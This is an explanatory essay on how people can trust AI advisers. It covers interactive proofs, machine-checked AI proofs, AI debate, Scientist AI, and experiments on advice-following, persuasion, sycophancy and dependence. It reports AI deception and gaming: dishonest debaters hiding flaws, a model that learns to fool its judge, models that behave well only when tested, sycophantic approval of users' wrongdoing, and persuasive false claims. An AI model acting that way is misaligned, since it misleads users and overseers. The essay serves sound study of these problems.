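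Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and an adviser tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the adviser whether he swapped them. The adviser can see the answer every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance that a bluffing adviser answers every round correctly is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20.

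Even if the man gives the claim only a 1 percent chance at first, ten correct answers multiply his odds by 1,024 and raise his confidence to about 91 percent, and twenty raise it to 99.99 percent. A treacherous adviser can hardly pass this test unless its claim is true. The twenty everyday successes, by contrast, gave the ministers no evidence against treachery, because a treacherous adviser would have had them too.

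The man learns only that the adviser can tell the balls apart. If both were red and one had a scratch he had overlooked, a bluffer would pass every round by looking for the scratch. The man also doesn't learn which ball is red, let alone what red looks like. He is justified in trusting a claim about something he can't perceive.

This kind of questioning works for much harder claims. Suppose the adviser says it has counted how many of the 1.1 trillion settings of the dam's forty gates keep the river below the flood mark. The ministers can't recount them, but they can check the count with a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered around 1990.

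A dam with two gates shows how it works. Let x be 1 if the first gate is open and 0 if it is shut, and let y do the same for the second gate. Suppose the river stays down if at least one gate is open. The formula x + y − xy then equals 1 for every safe setting and 0 for the unsafe one, so its sum over all four settings is the true number of safe settings, 3. A lying adviser claims the number is 4.

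1. The ministers ask for a formula in x alone, with the two possible values of y already added up. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The liar needs 4, so it sends 2x + 1.
2. The ministers pick a random number, say 7, and put it in place of x. The liar's formula gives 15, while the true one gives 8.
3. They ask for a formula in y alone, with x fixed at 7. The true one is 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The liar now needs 15, so it sends 7 + y.
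4. They pick another random number, say 5, for y. The liar's formula gives 12. The ministers work out 7 + 5 − 35 = −23 from the original formula, and they have caught the lie.

No gate can be "7 open", but the formula still has a value at 7, and the liar can't know in advance which value it will have to match. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lie survives a round only if the ministers happen to pick the number where the lines cross. If they choose from a million numbers, the liar's chance of success over both rounds is at most two in a million. For forty gates, the ministers need forty rounds and one calculation at the end. More complicated rules produce curves, which can cross more often than straight lines, so the ministers have to choose from a larger range of numbers.

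Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a checker with limited time can settle by questioning an untrusted Merlin. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long it took. "Limited" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The theorem shows that the two classes are the same. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. Arthur could never explore all the lines of play, but by questioning Merlin he can become almost certain of the answer in a reasonable time. He can't settle questions outside PSPACE this way, however powerful Merlin is.

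The theorem covers only questions that somebody has stated completely. The ministers could verify the count of safe settings and still lose the dam to the fault under its eastern end, which the formula left out. No real adviser has Merlin's powers. An adviser without good will can also choose which true claims to prove, and never mention the cable from the neighbouring country.

### Proofs that nobody has read

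In 2026 mathematicians began to accept answers from AI systems on a large scale because a program had checked them. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann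 Hypothesis* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why using one program to check another isn't circular. A language model is statistical, whereas Lean's kernel follows fixed rules, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The checkers of the Riemann proof took further precautions that suit an untrusted adviser. They worked from an inert copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere, and two of their programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

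Without such a check, fluent mathematics can be nearly worthless. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's 2025 attempt on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which people graded 200 AI solutions and found only 6.5 percent "meaningfully correct". Models have improved a lot since then, but a reader still can't tell whether a proof is correct by how well it reads.

People can also be certain of a result while misunderstanding the argument for it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that mathematicians gave a draft proof from ChatGPT to Aristotle, a program that writes Lean proofs, and it produced a complete formal proof. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that one step of the draft was wrong. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language to find out that Aristotle had replaced the faulty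 step with one that worked.

### Whether the question was the right one

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people wanted to know. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that Lean check the proof and people check the statement, and warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. This division saves a great deal of work because statements are usually short. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, while its proof takes hundreds of pages.

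It is easy to write a wrong statement in Lean. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets this can turn a hard problem into a trivial or false one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. They found 398 cases in which a program could prove a fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. The count includes some duplicates, since several collections are copies of others.

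*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes much further and argues that this translation makes automated proof a dead end. Its example is Euler's formula, that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. The formula holds for a cube, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had no formal way to exclude such "monsters", and a Lean definition can fail to exclude them too.

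That is a good reason to examine definitions, but it mostly doesn't apply to the strongest results of 2026, because people wrote the formal statements before anyone had a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Specialists review each statement, and AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove them, since a suspiciously easy success usually reveals a mistake in the statement. Contributors have corrected 291 statements so far. Similarly, independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis.

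AI systems can help with this work but don't always notice when a statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, found three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept trying increasingly drastic rewrites of the proofs, and a human eventually constructed counterexamples.

Even a perfectly translated question may not be the one somebody cares about. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The official description of the problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, allows such a force, so the proof resolves it. But the proof doesn't answer the question of a physicist who wants to know whether a singularity can develop with no force acting on the fluid.

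### Two advisers and a judge

Most advice comes with no formal statement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either. Suppose one adviser tells the ministers that the dam will hold, and its rival denies it. The rival has to point to a weak part of the argument, such as the strength of the eastern wall. The first adviser defends that part by breaking it into smaller claims, and the rival picks one of those to dispute. Eventually they disagree about something small enough for the judge to look up, such as what a laboratory report contains.

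If an argument splits every claim in two, forty times over, it ends in about 1.1 trillion small claims. The judge has to check only one of them, because the rival debater will pick a false one if there is any. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs, in which a limited judge (Arthur) questions a single powerful prover (Merlin), reach the same class of questions.

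Real advisers don't debate perfectly. In experiments in 2020, researchers found that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can find the false one. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the debater presents a thousand-step calculation to show that the valley will stay dry. Its rival knows the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be wrong, but it can't tell which. If it challenges a step at random, it will almost certainly pick a correct one and lose. An honest calculation of a thousand correct steps would look the same to the judge.

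*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and argue for a higher or lower one. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced, and it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power.

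The drawback is that the judge will reject some true arguments. Suppose the estimator gives each of the thousand steps a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent. The whole chain then has only a 37 percent chance of being right. At 99.99 percent per step, it has a 90 percent chance. When such tiny differences in the estimates decide the outcome, the prover can't win even if every step is correct. It has to find a sturdier argument, such as one in which several independent measurements support the same conclusion. Some true claims may have no sturdy argument that anyone can find. The original version of the paper defined sturdiness incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the main theorem.

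In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well debate works on actual judges, using 507 people and several AI models. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Some judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it.

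| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people's decline after hearing one adviser could be due to chance, and so could Claude Sonnet 4's decline after a debate. People's gain from debate was statistically significant, but they still chose wrongly 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

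The mixed results for AI judges matter because people can't personally judge the millions of answers used to train a model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer evidence on when debate helps such judges. On programming and logic problems, one model proposed a solution, another criticised it and a weaker one judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a minister reading two expert reports could also summarise objections without testing them.

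A model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts tends to find answers that fool the judge, and debate can also reduce this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge to train a Google model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic that also learned during training, the share peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near there for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. But when the researchers set no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. They had to limit criticisms to 150 words or fewer, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle points.

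Debate would mainly help the ministers understand the advice and have good reason to trust it, since it directs their attention to one small point they can settle. It depends less on good will than ordinary advice does, because the rival adviser gains by exposing a lie. But the rival can't expose an error it shares, and if nobody has surveyed the fault, neither adviser will bring it up.

### Where there is nothing to check against

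Miranda thinks that formal methods could eventually apply well beyond mathematics, and that even the structure of what people mean by love can in principle be expressed mathematically. If that is right, and a machine proved in Lean that the woman ought to stay with her husband, she would still have to decide whether its definitions of a promise and of a good life were right, which is most of what she was asking about. Several people have proposed ways to get good advice on questions like hers.

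The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney would rather have "savant" AIs, which lay out their reasons, than wise ones whose judgement is opaque. A wise AI might tell the woman to stay because of an intuition, formed from a great many lives, that she would regret leaving. A savant would set out how her husband's illness is likely to progress, what her work abroad would probably be like after so many years, and which of her statements conflict. She could check some of these points and weigh the rest herself.

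This helps with intelligibility, and with warranted trust to the extent that she can test the reasons. It does less for good will, because a savant that served the divorce lawyers could give her six true reasons to leave and omit a reason to stay. A model's written reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer. And Delaney's preference has a drawback if some good judgement can't be put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can explain why, and patients would die if a hospital ignored her until she could. For the woman's decision, the drawback seems worth accepting, because she can't tell a wise opaque adviser from a foolish one.

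The opposite hope is that AI systems could become good enough at philosophy for people to rely on their answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60 percent that an AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions. The post argues that even if AIs didn't find them, they would probably come closer than people do. One reason is that people already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. Another is that people acquired some philosophical ability even though evolution didn't select for it, while developers could aim for it directly.

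The post describes two ways to check such advice. One relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, and so produce AIs slightly better at philosophy than the human graders. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The post concedes that this process might not lead to the truth, since an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well and never agree.

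In experiments on debate, Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool its judge on mathematics problems. The researchers noticed because they could compare its answers with the correct ones. If a model learned to impress philosophers without being right, researchers would have no such check, and each new generation of models would learn from graders with the same fault.

In the other plan, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several very capable AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and others might prefer simple theories. Developers would see which rules worked best on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the AIs that used those rules the questions whose answers can't be checked. This seems more promising than the ladder, because the rules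 are partly tested against facts. But it assumes that what works for forecasting floods also works for ethics. Someone who starts out convinced that only her own family matters could reason very well and still reach selfish conclusions that are consistent and well argued.

If either plan worked, it would help most with the second condition, knowledge of interests, because it could settle what makes a life good. It would not ensure good will, since a machine can know what is right without aiming at it. Warranted trust would also remain difficult. The post recommends trusting AIs where different approaches converge, but agreement between models that learned from the same books is weak evidence, and the woman couldn't repeat the test herself.

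Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could warn humanity of a catastrophe, and wants to test how they reason. Tests of epistemic virtue would measure whether a system has the habits people want in a trusted adviser, such as honesty and giving probabilities that match how often things happen. A tester could ask about the dam twice, once as a minister who favours it and once as one who opposes it, and see whether the facts in the answer change. Goldhaber would also give AI systems a shared body of knowledge to reason from, which people could inspect. Two governments whose advisers disagreed could then trace the disagreement to a particular claim.

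These proposals help with knowledge of the facts and with warranted trust, and the tests could catch flattery, which is a failure of good will. But the tests can't rule out a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Somebody would also have to decide what goes into the shared body of knowledge, and an error there would mislead every adviser at once. Training is difficult too, because AI systems learn fastest where feedback is plentiful, as in mathematics and programming, and there is little feedback on decisions whose results take decades to appear. Goldhaber accepts that good reasoning in such fields would require a deliberate effort to collect examples of it, or elaborate systems of checks built around the models. An adviser still couldn't learn what is good for the woman from either the tests or the shared knowledge.

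In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's AI methods, and his colleagues proposed building an adviser with no aims. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that devises theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would keep track of their uncertainty, so if two theories fitted the evidence on the dam equally well, the answer would reflect both. The system would treat people's statements as things to explain, without assuming that they are true. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it as a guard that estimates the risk that another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea.

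The design tries to remove the need for good will. A system without aims has no reason to be honest until a decisive moment and then lie. Its honest probabilities would also help with knowledge of the facts. But users would need evidence that training had produced a system without aims, which is as hard to get as evidence that a system has good aims. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answers.

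Scientist AI would be an oracle, so it would have the weakness Szilard saw in human science advice, which is that it answers only the questions it is asked. The woman could ask how likely she is to be content in five years and get an excellent estimate, but never think to ask about the promise. Some questions would also require aims, which Scientist AI lacks. It couldn't decide on accuracy alone which of the three true forecasts to give the bank's depositors. Its designers could have it forecast what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, but that forecast might be wrong as soon as the depositors heard it.

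## How people respond to machine advice

A debate or a proof checker protects only the people who use one. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage usually has only the chatbot's answer and her own judgement to rely on. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on what people in her position do, and Anthropic has searched its own records for similar evidence.

### How often people follow the advice

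*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 people who broadly matched the British population and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In eight groups, people discussed a problem of their own with health, work or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three features: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to suggest concrete steps, and whether it could see personal details the participant had supplied. The control group talked about a hobby.

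Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, who had discussed hobbies with the model and received suggestions about them. Much of the first figure may therefore reflect how easy most suggestions are to try, or how readily people tell researchers that they tried them. Discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the figure by 16 percentage points. Within the advice groups, giving the model personal details raised it from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

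The control matters even more for judging whether the advice did any good. People who followed the advice agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale, and their well-being improved more than that of people who ignored it. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same pattern, so the improvement may not have come from what the advice said. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and start to feel better.

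Overall, people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone by the second session. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

People also followed advice on serious matters. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had followed the model's advice, and the rate stayed above 60 percent for advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't rely on a chatbot less when a mistake would do more harm. That would be worrying, but the trial didn't measure whether each person was right to follow the advice, and following high-stakes advice can be sensible, for example when it is to see a doctor.

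Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users followed advice more often. The trial is also limited because it relied on what people said they had done, covered one conversation with one model, and dealt mostly with fairly minor problems. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies before participants could see them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

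### Whether reasons make a difference

The trial doesn't show why people followed the advice. They might have weighed the model's reasons or deferred to it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate the two in three experiments on everyday moral choices. In one of these choices, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

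In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that a philosopher with a doctorate had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the machine, yet the advice influenced their answers equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or the machine.

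In the second experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot questions of their own before it advised them about a moral choice, which gave them a chance to learn whether it was any good. Half of them got useful answers. The others got nonsensical ones, such as a suggestion that a participant with lazy teammates hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. People noticed the difference, rating the quality of the bad adviser's answers at −33 and the good one's at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. Both chatbots then gave the same sensible-looking moral advice, and it changed people's answers just as much when it came from the bad adviser. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, but these participants seem to have ignored their adviser's track record.

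The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons the chatbot gave for its advice. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option. It gave one group ordinary reasons and another only a restatement of the situation. It told a third group that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and adding ordinary reasons made it no more persuasive. Adding the absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from selfishness. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire before they collected the data, so the finding needs to be replicated.

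They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. This check offers some protection, since people will stop listening to a chatbot that talks about sentient laptops. But it offers the woman almost none, because bad advice from a current model would still sound sensible.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that justifying the advice made no difference. It suggests that people accept moral advice readily because moral dilemmas are hard and have no agreed solution. Both sets of experiments used invented situations, so nobody lost money or upset a relative. People might examine the reasons more closely when the choice is their own.

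### How far a machine can move people

The chatbots in those experiments wrote a few sentences. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations in which the AI tried to persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

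The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This brought them to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation instead of about 12.

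Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A person who trusts her own sense of whether an adviser is honest would therefore be using a test that barely worked in these conversations.

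The number of claims has a large effect here, which is a little surprising because Landes and colleagues found that giving reasons added nothing. One explanation is that people treat a long list of points as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each point. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. The topics may also help explain the difference between the two results, since policy questions depend more on facts than a question about a broken promise to an uncle does.

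The effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

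So one conversation doesn't usually remake a person's opinions. But it can do lasting damage if she acts while its influence is fresh, for example by telling her husband that evening that she is leaving. These AI systems had instructions to argue for one side, which an adviser with good will would not do. The results therefore matter most for an adviser that lacks good will, such as one whose owner earns commissions from divorce lawyers.

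### Advisers that agree too readily

A machine can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved far more often than people, who did so in 39 percent of cases. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts in which someone described a quarrel, asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong, and was told they were. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of these posts. They also approved of 47 percent of a third set of actions, which involved things like lying or forging a signature.

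In the headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, since the forum's own approval rate was zero and no percentage increase on zero would give 51.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such approval affects them. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a model that did one or the other. The table compares those who received approval with those who received disapproval.

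| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. Neither a warmer tone nor the label on the reply changed these effects, although people said they trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

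People preferred the adviser that approved of them. They rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

These experiments compared an approving adviser with a disapproving one, but had no neutral adviser. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in results came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case they were not wrong to feel more certain.

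Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, found sycophancy in 9 percent of these. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, who counted any clear approval of the user's action. Anthropic's grader used a narrower definition, which covered behaviour such as excessive praise or giving up a position under pressure.

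Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of the conversations where the user pushed back and in 9 percent of the others. Arguing with an adviser is a natural way to test it. But if a user objects to Claude's advice and it gives way, she may think the advice was wrong, when Claude may have given way only because she objected.

Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships and trained its next models on them. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused this, because much else had changed between the two models.

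### Coming back every day

Most of these studies covered a single conversation, while a perfect adviser would presumably be around for years. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

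In all three groups, as people kept using the chatbot over a period of days, they found it more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. How competent, useful or close it seemed didn't depend on whether it knew anything about the person.

Personalisation had smaller and less consistent effects. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. The questionnaire group then largely caught up. In the British trial, personal details made people slightly more likely to report following advice, but that trial asked what people had done weeks later, while the other study asked about willingness on the day. People whose chatbot remembered them also disclosed more personal information as the week went on, but they didn't describe their conversations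 as more intimate than other people did.

By the end of the week, the plain-chatbot and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. The questionnaire group did not, and it was more comfortable asking experts than the plain-chatbot group was. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a large file feels like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a friend and can more easily replace one.

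That explanation is a guess, and the chatbots may not have caused the drop. Every participant used one, so the study can't rule out that five days of thinking about difficult relationships alone made people warier of asking friends. The difference between the groups is firmer evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to their chatbots. It suggests that designers can influence whether an adviser draws people away from one another.

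Strong dependence is too rare for a study of this size to say much about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A Claude model classified each conversation by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, her value judgements or her actions, so that they no longer fitted the facts or her own values. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives these rates for the most severe category:

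| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgement to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, and about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of the more serious cases daily.

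In roughly 1 in 3,900 conversations, the user treated Claude as an absolute authority. Some called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions, and said it knew better than they did. Others couldn't decide whether to shower or eat first without asking it. More often, people who gave Claude authority treated it as an expert or a mentor. Users usually deferred to Claude without being pressured. They asked what to do or say, and Claude told them, sometimes writing the exact message to send to a partner and specifying when to send it.

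Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and seldom saw harm itself, because they looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow people afterwards. Deferring to advice isn't always a mistake, since people sensibly follow their doctors. But some users came back to say that they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once, and some of them said, "It wasn't me."

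### What approval tells a builder

Companies learn about their AI advisers partly from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions had a higher rate of thumbs up than average. People who rate answers aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Still, a company that kept the interactions with the most approval would have kept a disproportionate share of the potentially distorting ones.

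Approval ratings fell well below average when people had acted on the advice and regretted it. They stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, because most of them still believed it. Asking people to rate advice later is therefore better than asking them at once, but it reveals only the mistakes they have discovered.

Developers also train preference models to predict which answers people would prefer, and use the predictions to train the adviser. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the adviser to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. In the chosen answers, the adviser took over the user's judgement about as often as in answers picked at random. So the preference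 model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers, whereas raw approval might have encouraged them.

Ratings do provide some information. The people who heard about interpretive dance and potted plants gave that chatbot terrible ratings, so a builder can use ratings to find answers that are absurd or irrelevant. Ratings can also show whether people found an answer clear and want to come back. They are poor evidence that the facts are right, since people who heard false claims hardly noticed. They can also mislead a builder about good will, because a flatterer scores higher than an honest critic.

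To judge the advice itself, a builder needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the adviser. Researchers can check factual claims separately. They can apply Goldhaber's test to a quarrel, describing it once as the wife and once as the husband. They can also follow people for months and compare them with a control group, as the British trial did for a few weeks. When Anthropic trained its newer models on the artificial conversations about relationships, a separate copy of Claude graded the models' answers against the company's written principles. This avoids rewarding whatever users enjoy, but it replaces the users' idea of good advice with the company's, and a user who disagrees can't correct it by pressing a button.

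## How advice turns into rule

People sometimes regret following an AI adviser's advice. But in a standard economic model, people who know less than their adviser often do best to let it decide, even when its goals differ slightly from theirs. An adviser that always knew more than everyone else might therefore end up ruling without seeking power.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed adviser who sends a message to someone whose decision then affects them both. Suppose the ministers have agreed to build the dam and must choose its height. The best height is between 0 and 100 metres, and the ministers consider every height in that range equally likely to be best. The adviser knows the best height exactly but always prefers a dam 5 metres higher, perhaps because the adviser's maker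 sells concrete, and the ministers know this. If we count 100 metres as 1, the adviser's bias is 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the height it wants and the height the ministers build.

The adviser can't credibly report the exact height. If the ministers believed its figures, it would add 5 metres to each figure. The ministers would expect this and subtract 5 metres, so the adviser would add 10, and so on.

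It can credibly give a rough answer, because a false one would usually move the ministers further than it wants. With this bias, it can use at most three messages:

| Message | Best height | What the ministers build |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13.3 m | 6.7 m |
| Medium | 13.3 to 46.7 m | 30 m |
| High | 46.7 to 100 m | 73.3 m |

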